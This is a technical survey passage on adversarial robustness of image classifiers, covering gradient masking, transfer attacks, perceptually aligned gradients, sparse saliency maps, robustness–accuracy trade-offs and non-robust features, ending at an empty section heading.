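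Repeating the check with larger steps reveals the problem. At h = 8, the average slope is about +0.05, which has the opposite sign to the derivative. The sign matters more than the size here, because the size can be wrong even without gradient masking. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that linear predictions for ordinary image encoders, which have no gradient-masking defence, have the wrong size at distances well below one grey level.

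A defence can be fully differentiable and still mask its gradient, as Athalye and colleagues noted. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) argue in *DRIFT* that their defence avoids false robustness partly because it is differentiable. The defence places four small filters in front of a fixed classifier and trains them so that the gradients through different filters point in unrelated directions. An attack computed through one filter should then fail on the others.

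This protects less well against an attacker who combines the filters. Suppose the four gradients have equal length G and are at right angles to each other. A step along their sum raises the loss through all four filters at a rate of G/2, half the rate of an attack aimed at a single filter. Guesmi and Shafique's theorem covers only perturbations computed on one filter.

Guesmi and Shafique's headline result is also easy to misread, because the attacker knew the classifier but not that the filters existed. On ImageNet, one defended network kept 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 84.7% on clean images. The accuracy under attack measures how well attacks on the bare classifier transfer to the defended one, and the filters had trained on attacks of that kind. Guesmi and Shafique also report gains against attackers who know about the filters, which is the more relevant test.

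### Why transferred attacks expose masking

A transferred attack gets its gradient from a substitute network, so masking in the target can't interfere with the search. The cosine between two networks' gradients, which Demontis and colleagues linked to transfer, helps predict when such an attack will succeed. Let ĝ be the substitute's input gradient and g the target's. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step on the substitute is εĝ/‖ĝ‖. If the target's loss is nearly linear, that step raises it by

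ε · (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

The attack therefore works well when the target has a large gradient and the two gradients point in similar directions. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the substitute's loss changes when the substitute is trained on a different sample of data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may find a peak in the loss that exists only in the substitute. Simpler, more strongly regularised networks tend to have losses that vary less, so they make better substitutes.

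The formula relies on the target's loss being nearly linear, and masking can break that assumption. Transfer can therefore succeed against a masked network, even though the network's gradient may point anywhere and the formula seems to predict failure. In the rippled example, a smooth substitute with a slope of +0.05 would send the attacker to t = 8. The two gradients point in opposite directions at the image, with a cosine of −1, but the transferred attack succeeds because it follows the slope across the whole budget. When transfer works much better than the cosine predicts, masking is a likely reason.

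*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that the choice of substitute can decide the outcome of a transfer attack. The study attacked a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one at 4/255, on images that all the networks in the comparison classified correctly. Direct PGD broke 32.2% of images on the robust network, but examples from the standard network broke only 0.4%. Examples from the robust network broke 5.6% of images on the standard one, so transfer was weak in both directions even though the two networks share an architecture.

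The study explains this with maps that mark each pixel value as sensitive in the positive direction, the negative direction or neither. The maps of robust networks overlapped, even across architectures, while those of standard networks had almost nothing in common with each other or with the robust networks' maps. Adversarial examples transferred among four robust classifiers caused misclassifications on between 1.4% and 13.6% of images.

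A test that uses only a standard substitute may reveal no weakness in an adversarially trained network, even when a direct attack would make the network misclassify a third of the images. A robust substitute is better but still misses many successful attacks. The transfer rate among the four robust classifiers averaged 5.8%, while direct attacks succeeded on 14% to 42% of images. For these classifiers, the paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", overstates the result.

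Purifiers are defences that clean an image before passing it to a classifier. One study put eight of them in front of the same ResNet-50. PGD run without accounting for the purifier fooled the combined systems on an average of 16% of images. Running PGD through a simple substitute purifier and averaging over its random draws fooled the same systems on 79%. About 7 percentage points of each figure come from images that the systems misclassified after purification even without an attack. The attack also transfers more easily here than it would between completely separate systems, because the substitute and the tested systems share a classifier.

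The same experiments show the limits of BPDA. Treating the purifier's derivative as 1 works for blurring, which barely changes the image. Purifiers based on diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it, change it much more. On DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, BPDA with averaging succeeded on 16% of images and the substitute purifier on 64%. *Auto-ART* notes that evaluations of diffusion purifiers have sometimes computed the gradient incorrectly.

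### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of masking can be in image classifiers trained by trial and error. During training, the network draws a label for each image and gets a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. It draws half the time from its own predicted probabilities and half the time uniformly at random.

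This method amounts to ordinary training that skips images at random and gives less weight to those whose correct label the network considers unlikely. The loss is −log p_y when the network draws the correct label and zero otherwise, so each image's update is, on average, the usual cross-entropy update multiplied by the chance of drawing the correct label. With ten classes, that chance lies between 5% and 55%. Training also lasted 2,000 epochs, compared with 100 for the supervised network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from that of longer training.

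The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a six-layer network. RL stands for reinforcement learning, and the last two columns add adversarial training.

| Test | Supervised | RL | Supervised, adversarial | RL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.7% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| Examples from the supervised network, ℓ2 7.0 | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
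| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0.3% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| AutoAttack, targeted APGD | 13.6% | 13.7% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| AutoAttack, Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

RL raised accuracy under the main test from 5% to 56% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100 (from 3% to 13%) and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (from 6% to 18%).

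Zou and colleagues explain the result with several measures of the gradient. On clean images, the RL network's average gradient was only about 10% smaller than the supervised network's (1.95 against 2.16), but its direction changed more when they added a little noise. The networks differed much more during the attack. The cosine between successive gradients stayed near 0.8 for the supervised network but fell to around −0.2 for the RL network. The gradient's length was about 0.6 for the supervised network and 0.1 for the RL network. A negative cosine means the gradient tends to reverse after each step, as it would if PGD kept jumping back and forth over a peak.

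These measures help explain why PGD failed, but they don't show that the RL network is robust. Zou and colleagues' theorem doesn't show this either, because it bounds how far the loss can rise only along the path that PGD takes, and adversarial examples may lie elsewhere.

Adversarial examples made on the supervised network cut the RL network's accuracy to 8.3% at the same budget, so its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that. Zou and colleagues accept this and conclude that RL makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. When they raised the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 2.0, the RL network's accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 69.1%, which also suggests masking.

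Their ℓ∞ results give an even tighter limit. If no value changes by more than 16/255, the ℓ2 length of the whole change is at most 16/255 × √3,072, or about 3.5, so an ℓ2 budget of 7.0 also allows it. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 left the RL network with 4.2% accuracy. If both tests used the same network, its robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget is therefore at most 4.2%, and the reported 55.8% is more than 50 points too high.

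Zou and colleagues attribute the difference between the two norms to the sign operation in the ℓ∞ attack, which they say discards the information that RL disrupts. But the ℓ2 attack also ignores the gradient's size, because it divides each gradient by its length. The ℓ2 attack may have worked badly. It left an ordinary supervised ResNet-18 with 46.1% accuracy and a pre-trained one with 67.6%. Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother representations in deeper networks. A failing attack is much more likely, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 had no accuracy left under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows far smaller changes than the ℓ2 attack did. The attack code came from CleverHans, one of the libraries in which Pintor and colleagues found that PGD could discard successful adversarial examples. If that bug was still present, it would do the most harm to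 an attack that keeps reversing direction.

AutoAttack removed almost all of RL's advantage. The Square Attack figures may be cumulative, since AutoAttack normally runs its attacks in sequence and reports the accuracy left after each one. If so, Square Attack broke another 2 to 3% of images after the gradient attacks had finished. If the figures are separate, Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on all four networks. Either way, the gradient attacks missed adversarial examples even on the networks without RL.

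Combining RL with adversarial training is more promising. Its 48.6% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD is also badly inflated, given its 8.5% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. But it beat supervised adversarial training by 13 points under both ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255 and the last stage of AutoAttack, and by 21 points on transferred examples. Masking can't easily explain an advantage that appears in all three tests, so some of the advantage is probably real.

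The baseline was weak, however. Zou and colleagues trained it against FGSM with a budget of 3/255, less than half the 8/255 used in the ℓ∞ test. It reached only 25.1% accuracy in that test, and under the ℓ2 attack it did no better than the network without adversarial training. Mądry's network has about the same clean accuracy as the combined method and keeps 44.0% under the full AutoAttack at 8/255, while the combined method keeps 38.5% under PGD alone. Mądry's network is also much larger, so the gap doesn't show that RL does harm. A fair test would train the same six-layer network with supervised learning against multi-step attacks at 8/255, for the roughly 300 minutes that the RL runs took. Supervised training took only 20 minutes, so the extra time would allow a much stronger form of adversarial training.

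## Why the gradients of robust networks resemble images

The input gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise when displayed as a picture, while that of an adversarially trained network often traces the outline of the object in the photograph. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues first reported this difference, which was surprising because the adversarial training objective does not reward recognisable gradients. Such gradients might help make a network robust or only accompany robustness.

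### How researchers measure the resemblance

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish three effects called "perceptually aligned gradients". First, the gradients of robust networks highlight the parts of an image that matter to people. Second, repeatedly following the gradient for a chosen class makes an image look like that class, so a robust classifier can serve as a crude image generator. Third, averaging a network's gradient over many noisy copies of an image gives a sharper picture than a single gradient does.

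Some researchers judge the resemblance by eye, while others calculate it, often with the alignment measure of Etmann and colleagues, which compares the gradient of the predicted class's score with the image itself. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* divides that measure by the length of the image, which gives the absolute value of the cosine between the gradient and the image. On CIFAR-10 this value averaged 0.008 for ordinary networks and 0.031 for PGD-trained ones. Two random directions would average about 0.014. So although a robust network's gradient may look like the image, the two are nearly at right angles.

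### The argument from linear classifiers

As noted earlier, the alignment measure equals the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary when a classifier is linear and has no bias term. This is because an attacker has to move the score w·x by its full size to change the label, and each unit of distance along w, the most efficient direction, changes the score by ‖w‖:

distance = ∣w·x∣ / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · ∣cos(x, w)∣

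For an image of a given length, the decision boundary is farther away only if the weights are more closely aligned with the image or its negative.

Small cosines are enough to give distances close to those measured on CIFAR-10. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, so cosines of 0.008 and 0.031 correspond to distances of 0.22 and 0.87. The measured median distances for those deep networks were 0.23 and 0.77. The match must be partly luck, because on MNIST the same calculation gives 1.2 for PGD-trained networks whose measured distance was 4.3.

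A bias term breaks the equality between alignment and distance to the boundary. In the earlier linear example, an image with a score of 0.9 is 1.6 from the boundary whether the score comes from w·x or from b. If the score comes entirely from b, the image is at right angles to the weights, so the alignment is zero.

Deep networks have many bias terms. Etmann and colleagues proved that each class score of a ReLU network splits exactly into two parts:

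Ψ(x) = x·∇ₓΨ(x) + β(x)

Here β(x) is the combined contribution of the biases. Now let g be the gradient of the gap between the top two scores, and let β be the biases' contribution to that gap. If the network were linear around the image, the distance to the boundary would satisfy

linearised distance ≤ ∣x·g∣/‖g‖ + ∣β∣/‖g‖

An image that is far from the boundary must therefore have a well-aligned gradient, a large bias term or both. But an image with one or both can still be close to the boundary, because the two parts of the score can cancel or the real boundary can be closer than the linear estimate.

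To test the link, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with different strengths of gradient penalty. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and linearised distance were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The ImageNet gradients pointed away from the image about as often as towards it, so many resembled its photographic negative. The alignment measure ignores sign, so its rise means that the gradients moved closer to either the image or its negative. The linear argument explains the trend across networks much better than it explains which images are robust.

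### Training for image-like gradients

If image-like gradients help cause robustness, training for them should make a network robust. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* with a method called JARN. A small adaptor converted the classifier's input gradients to the colour range of images. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell the converted gradients from real images, while the classifier learned to make them harder to tell apart.

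JARN's gradients looked more like the images than an ordinary network's did. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 93.9%. Under PGD at 8/255, its accuracy fell from 50.0% with five steps to 27.6% with ten and 15.5% with twenty, so the attack had clearly not converged. An ordinarily trained network had zero accuracy under the 20-step attack. Croce and Hein later found that AutoAttack reduced JARN's accuracy to 0.26%.

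Chan and colleagues had checked for gradient masking and correctly found that transferred attacks did worse than direct ones. The gradient-free Square Attack also did badly and left accuracy at 71.4%. The gradient was useful for finding attacks, but the original attack had stopped too early. Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021), in *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, list the 0.26% result under the version of JARN that adds one-step adversarial training. That is probably a mistake, because the network that Croce and Hein tested had 93.8% clean accuracy, which matches plain JARN, while the combined version had 84.8%.

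Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, ran a better test. They trained on unmodified images only, with this loss:

CE(f(x), y) + λ · Σ_c [ 1 − cos(∇ₓf_c(x), g(x, c)) ]

The sum runs over all classes c, and g(x, c) is a target direction that should make the image look more like class c. Unlike a penalty on gradient size, the cosine doesn't reward small gradients.

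Nobody knows the ideal target, so Ganz and colleagues tried four. Three of them point from the image x to a representative r of class c, so that g = r − x. The representative is one arbitrary training image, the average of the class, or the nearest image from a sample of the class. The fourth target comes from a diffusion model that generates pictures. It estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Subtracting the score without a class label from the score with one leaves the direction that makes the class itself more probable:

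∇ log p(c ∣ x) = ∇ log p(x ∣ c) − ∇ log p(x)

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
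| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Under the ℓ2 attack, the survival rate was about 70% for both the diffusion targets and ℓ2 adversarial training. The difference in robust accuracy comes from clean accuracy, which the gradient targets reduced by 15 points. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the diffusion targets did much worse than ℓ∞ adversarial training.

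The diffusion targets beat adversarial training under the ℓ2 attack by 18 to 20 points on a vision transformer and on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images. However, these baselines were weak. Adversarial training gave the transformer only 62% to 73% clean accuracy, and even the ResNet-18 baseline's 37.6% is about 13 points below the figure in Pan and Yao's benchmark for multi-step training at the same budget.

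Using one arbitrary picture per class as a crude target was enough for 46.6% robust accuracy, perhaps because training towards a fixed representative pulls the network towards a very smooth classifier. If the network's score for class c were −½‖x − r‖², where r is the class's representative, its gradient would be exactly r − x, and the difference between any two classes' scores would be linear in x. The result therefore suggests that much of the benefit comes from smoothness rather than from any resemblance to what people see.

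Ganz and colleagues also added their loss to adversarial training. With ℓ2 training, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.9 points under the ℓ2 attack and 3.9 under the ℓ∞ attack, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3. With TRADES on a larger network, accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.5% to 45.8%, and clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points. But Croce and Hein measured 53.1% for the original TRADES network at almost the same budget. The extra loss may have made up for a poor baseline, and it might add less to a well-tuned one.

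Masking probably doesn't explain most of the gain over ordinary training. AutoAttack fooled JARN on nearly every image, but it didn't do so with these networks. Accuracy with the diffusion targets also fell, as it should, when the attack budget doubled, reaching 30.4% under the ℓ2 attack and 1.9% under the ℓ∞ attack. However, AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defence, and Ganz and colleagues took their seven other attacks ready-made from the Foolbox library. An attack designed for networks with deliberately steered gradients might lower the measured accuracy.

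### When the most aligned network isn't the most robust

*Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* compares the gradient with a different direction, from the image to the nearest possible image of the closest wrong class. This is a more natural choice than the image itself, since it is the shortest route to a real change of class. For two inputs from different classes, and a network that is linear around both,

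distance from x₁ to the boundary + distance from x₂ to the boundary = ‖x₂ − x₁‖ · α

where α is the cosine between the gradient and the line joining the inputs. The formula also assumes that each input's nearest boundary is the one between these two classes.

One test used points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, where the correct direction is known. The best boundary lies halfway, 0.15 from every point. As predicted, the measured distance was between 0.148 and 0.151 times α for all three training methods.

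The direction isn't known for real images, so the study estimated one with a generative network. The table compares ordinary training, the study's alignment penalty and PGD training. The last three columns show the ℓ∞ budget at which accuracy fell to 50% under the stronger of PGD and Square Attack, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1.

| Dataset | Alignment, ordinary | Alignment, penalty | Alignment, PGD | Budget, ordinary | Budget, penalty | Budget, PGD |
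|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 0.659 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.0058 | 0.0076 | 0.0073 |
| Drawn squares | 0.026 | 0.926 | 0.222 | 0.031 | 0.405 | 0.337 |
| MNIST, 3s and 5s | 0.171 | 0.678 | 0.345 | 0.198 | 0.351 | 0.495 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.016 | 0.163 | 0.081 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| MNIST | 0.075 | 0.592 | 0.181 | 0.171 | 0.308 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

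The penalty improved robustness on all six datasets, which supports Ganz and colleagues' result. But on both versions of MNIST and on the X-rays, the PGD-trained networks were the most robust even though the networks trained with the penalty were the most aligned. On the full MNIST set, the networks trained with the penalty had more than three times the alignment of the PGD-trained ones but withstood perturbations only 63% as large. PGD training must therefore also improve robustness in other ways, and the study suggests that it makes networks more locally linear.

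### Changes that leave the set of real images

A toy experiment by Ganz and colleagues shows that a network can be accurate but needlessly fragile. The data lay on a straight line in a plane, in clusters that alternated between two classes. Neighbouring clusters were about 45 units apart, so boundaries halfway between them would withstand almost any attack of length 15. An ordinary network classified every clean test point correctly, but its boundary ran close to the line, and attacks of that length reduced its accuracy to zero. Training the gradient to point towards the nearest example of the other class raised accuracy under attack to 75.5%.

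Srinivas and colleagues apply the same idea to images. They assume that real images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change along the manifold gives another plausible image, while a change at right angles to it gives something like added static. They split the gradient into these two parts and prove that, for very small random noise,

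(average squared change in output from off-manifold noise) / (average squared change from all noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

If the on-manifold part has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 4, the ratio is 4²/(3² + 4²), or 64%. If training shrinks the off-manifold part to 1, the ratio falls to 10%, and the gradient looks mostly like a plausible change to an image. A network that largely ignores static must therefore have such a gradient. This relationship is an identity, so it doesn't establish which property comes first.

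Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training shrinks the off-manifold part of the gradient because the gradient penalty penalises both parts equally. The network needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but the off-manifold part can shrink without hurting accuracy on the training images. They don't have a rigorous proof of this for deep networks.

Their experiments fit the explanation. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including gradient penalties, random smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training, and estimated the manifold with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They measured how closely each gradient resembled an image by comparing it with a diffusion model's score, using LPIPS, a similarity measure that matches human judgement well.

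With weak regularisation, networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Stronger regularisation first reduced only the off-manifold sensitivity, and the gradients became more image-like. Beyond a certain point, the networks also became insensitive to changes along the manifold. Accuracy then fell steeply, and the gradients became less image-like.

Srinivas and colleagues add that an ideal classifier's gradient should cover only the parts of an image that carry information about the class, such as the bird and not the sky behind it. In one test, they added a meaningless letter A to MNIST images. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. The prediction is weaker when there are many varied classes, because the background often carries information about the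 class too.

### Why some robust gradients are sparse

Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks also tend to have sparse gradients, with most values near zero and a few large ones. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the shape of the perturbation budget. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can raise a nearly linear loss with gradient g by up to ε‖g‖₁, so adversarial training acts like a penalty on the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which favours sparsity. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same ℓ2 length, but the first has an ℓ1 norm of 1 and the second 1.42.

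Lunk and colleagues made this precise for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the number of training examples and hidden units grows and the budget shrinks to zero, the trained networks approach a classifier f with the lowest possible loss on the data distribution. Where several classifiers tie, training picks one that minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · (complexity of f)

The complexity is the smallest weight penalty with which a very wide network could represent f, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to the perturbation budget.

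The assumptions are strong:

- Training has to come very close to the best possible weights.
- Weight decay must shrink in proportion to the budget, so that α is neither zero nor infinite.
- The objective is a relative of TRADES that matches Mądry's only for special losses, and cross-entropy isn't one of them.
- The data must have positive density throughout the input region. This conflicts with the low-dimensional manifold that Srinivas and colleagues assume, so the two theories can't simply be combined.

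The theorem also concerns the average ℓ1 norm and doesn't guarantee that any particular gradient has many zeros.

Experiments on deeper networks agree with it. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger ℓ∞ budgets went with smaller ℓ1 norms and with more gradient values below a fixed threshold. The second result is weak evidence, because shrinking a gradient pushes more of its values below any threshold without changing its shape. Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem by using the ratio of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms:

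(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

The sparsity measure is 0 when all d values have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. As the theory predicts, it rose with the ℓ∞ budget but not with ℓ2 adversarial training or more weight decay.

That contrast also means sparsity can't fully explain why gradients resemble images. The ℓ2-trained networks of Srinivas and colleagues had image-like gradients, so a gradient can resemble an image without becoming sparser.

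### Which way the link runs

Image-like gradients result mainly from robust training. Gradient penalties, random smoothing and adversarial training all produce them, although none is designed to change how the gradient looks.

Image-like gradients may also be a partial cause of robustness, since training for them directly improves it. But neither Ganz and colleagues nor the alignment-penalty study held the size and curvature of the gradient fixed, so changes in these, rather than in the gradient's direction, may explain the improvement. Separating these effects would require comparing networks whose gradients match in size and curvature and differ only in how much they resemble images.

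Image-like gradients are most useful as a sign of robustness when comparing networks trained in the same way. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD at different budgets, the correlation between robustness and alignment with the nearest wrong class was 0.996, though on the chest X-rays it was only 0.28. Comparisons across training methods can be misleading. JARN's gradients looked like images, but AutoAttack broke almost every prediction.

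## Distributions on which robustness must cost accuracy

Robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. A better training method or a larger network might close the gap, but researchers have proved that for some distributions no classifier, whatever its size or training, reaches both the best possible clean accuracy and the best possible robust accuracy. Whether this explains the gap on photographs depends on how well photographs meet the proofs' assumptions.

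### One good feature and many weak ones

The best-known example comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent draws from N(ηy, 1)

N(ηy, 1) is the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. If p is 0.95, the first feature gives the right label 95% of the time. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of the other features has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

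An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can move the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that relies on the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The first feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

### Why no classifier avoids the trade-off

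A cleverer classifier might seem able to combine the two kinds of feature and do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it can't. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. The weak features of a +1 input then have the same distribution as the unperturbed weak features of a −1 input, and vice versa.

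Sometimes x₁ and the weak features point to the same class, and sometimes they disagree. Let e_a be the chance that the classifier goes against both when they agree, and e_d the chance that it sides with x₁ when they disagree. On clean inputs the weak features always come from the true class, so

clean error = p · e_a + (1 − p) · e_d

Under attack they always come from the wrong class. If x₁ is right, the classifier has to side with it to be correct. If x₁ is wrong too, the classifier has to go against both. Therefore

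accuracy under this attack = p · e_d + (1 − p) · e_a

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p · e_d + p²/(1 − p) · e_a. This product is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, because p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p when p is at least one half. Robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under any single attack, so it is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error, which completes the proof.

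With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it. The proof covers every classifier, although *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers.

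Tsipras and colleagues also showed that ordinary training produces the fragile classifier. When the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975, a support vector machine, a standard type of linear classifier, has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, its clean and robust accuracy are both p.

The trade-off depends on the numbers in the example. If p were 1, the first feature would always be correct, and robustness would not reduce accuracy. The budget also has to be large compared with the weak features' signal. At a budget of 0.003 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features would still be 99.7% accurate under attack. The weak features must also be able to correct mistakes that the first feature makes, because otherwise ignoring them would not reduce accuracy.

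Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Feature i adds w_i times its average correlation with the label to the classifier's margin, and an ℓ∞ attack can subtract ε∣w_i∣. A feature therefore helps under attack only if its correlation is larger than ε. As expected, adversarial training left weight only on the strongly correlated pixels. On the training images, it lowered clean accuracy from 98% to 94% and raised accuracy under attack from 14% to 76%. The published test figures must contain a mistake, because they give the robust classifier higher accuracy under attack (74.65%) than on clean images (70.05%).

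### Non-robust features in photographs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether real images contain anything like the weak features. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

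In its main experiment, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" built a training set in which only non-robust features should match the labels. It picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. Most of the labels look wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on these images correctly labelled 63.3% of the unmodified test images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

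Some of that accuracy could come from robust features, if the perturbations slightly strengthened them too. A second version of the experiment makes this much less likely. It gave every image of a class the same target, so all the cats might be labeled "dog". A network that relied on robust features would then classify the cats in the test set as dogs, but test accuracy was still 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, test accuracy was 87.9% in the first version of the experiment and 64.4% in the second.

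Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, a training set with mainly robust features. They altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to a chosen image x, then gave the altered image x's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the network trained on them had almost none.

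These experiments show that networks can learn features that work on new images but that a small perturbation can reverse. They don't show that a network must use such features to be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a distribution that has non-robust features, but on which some classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy. Ordinary training fails to find that classifier.

### Adversarial examples that don't use these features

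*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10. The two relabelled training sets gave test accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, so the main finding holds up, although the second figure is 10 percentage points lower than the original.

The network trained on the robust training set had 84.5% clean accuracy, but only 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 83.2% and 61.6% at the same two budgets. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues blame the training set instead. At 8/255, most successful attacks on their network appeared to use non-robust features, so the network had probably relearned such features during ordinary training on images meant to exclude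 them.

To tell which attacks use features, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. The copies should also respond to a perturbation that changes a real pattern in the data, but barely react to an "adversarial bug", which exploits a quirk of one network. The score is the difference between the copies' average output before and after the perturbation, divided by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 suggests a bug, and a score near 1 suggests that the image now looks like the other class to all the copies.

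| Network | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Bugs were common at small budgets and almost disappeared at large ones. Other tests suggest that the score measures something real. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples designed not to fool the copies, and repeated the relabelling experiments with them. Test accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance, so the network learned nothing about the classes from these perturbations. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes also restored the original label for 86% of these examples, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial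 examples.

The score is an imperfect test because all the copies share an architecture. It would count a real feature that only one copy learned as a bug, and a flaw common to every copy as a feature.

The argument from weak features applies only to attacks that use features, because removing a bug doesn't require a network to ignore anything predictive. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255, it reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. Earlier work had found that the method gives some robustness to small perturbations without lowering clean accuracy. But the method didn't make the features harder to change. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change them was 0.013 with or without it, and 0.051 for an adversarially trained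 network.

### The superposition account

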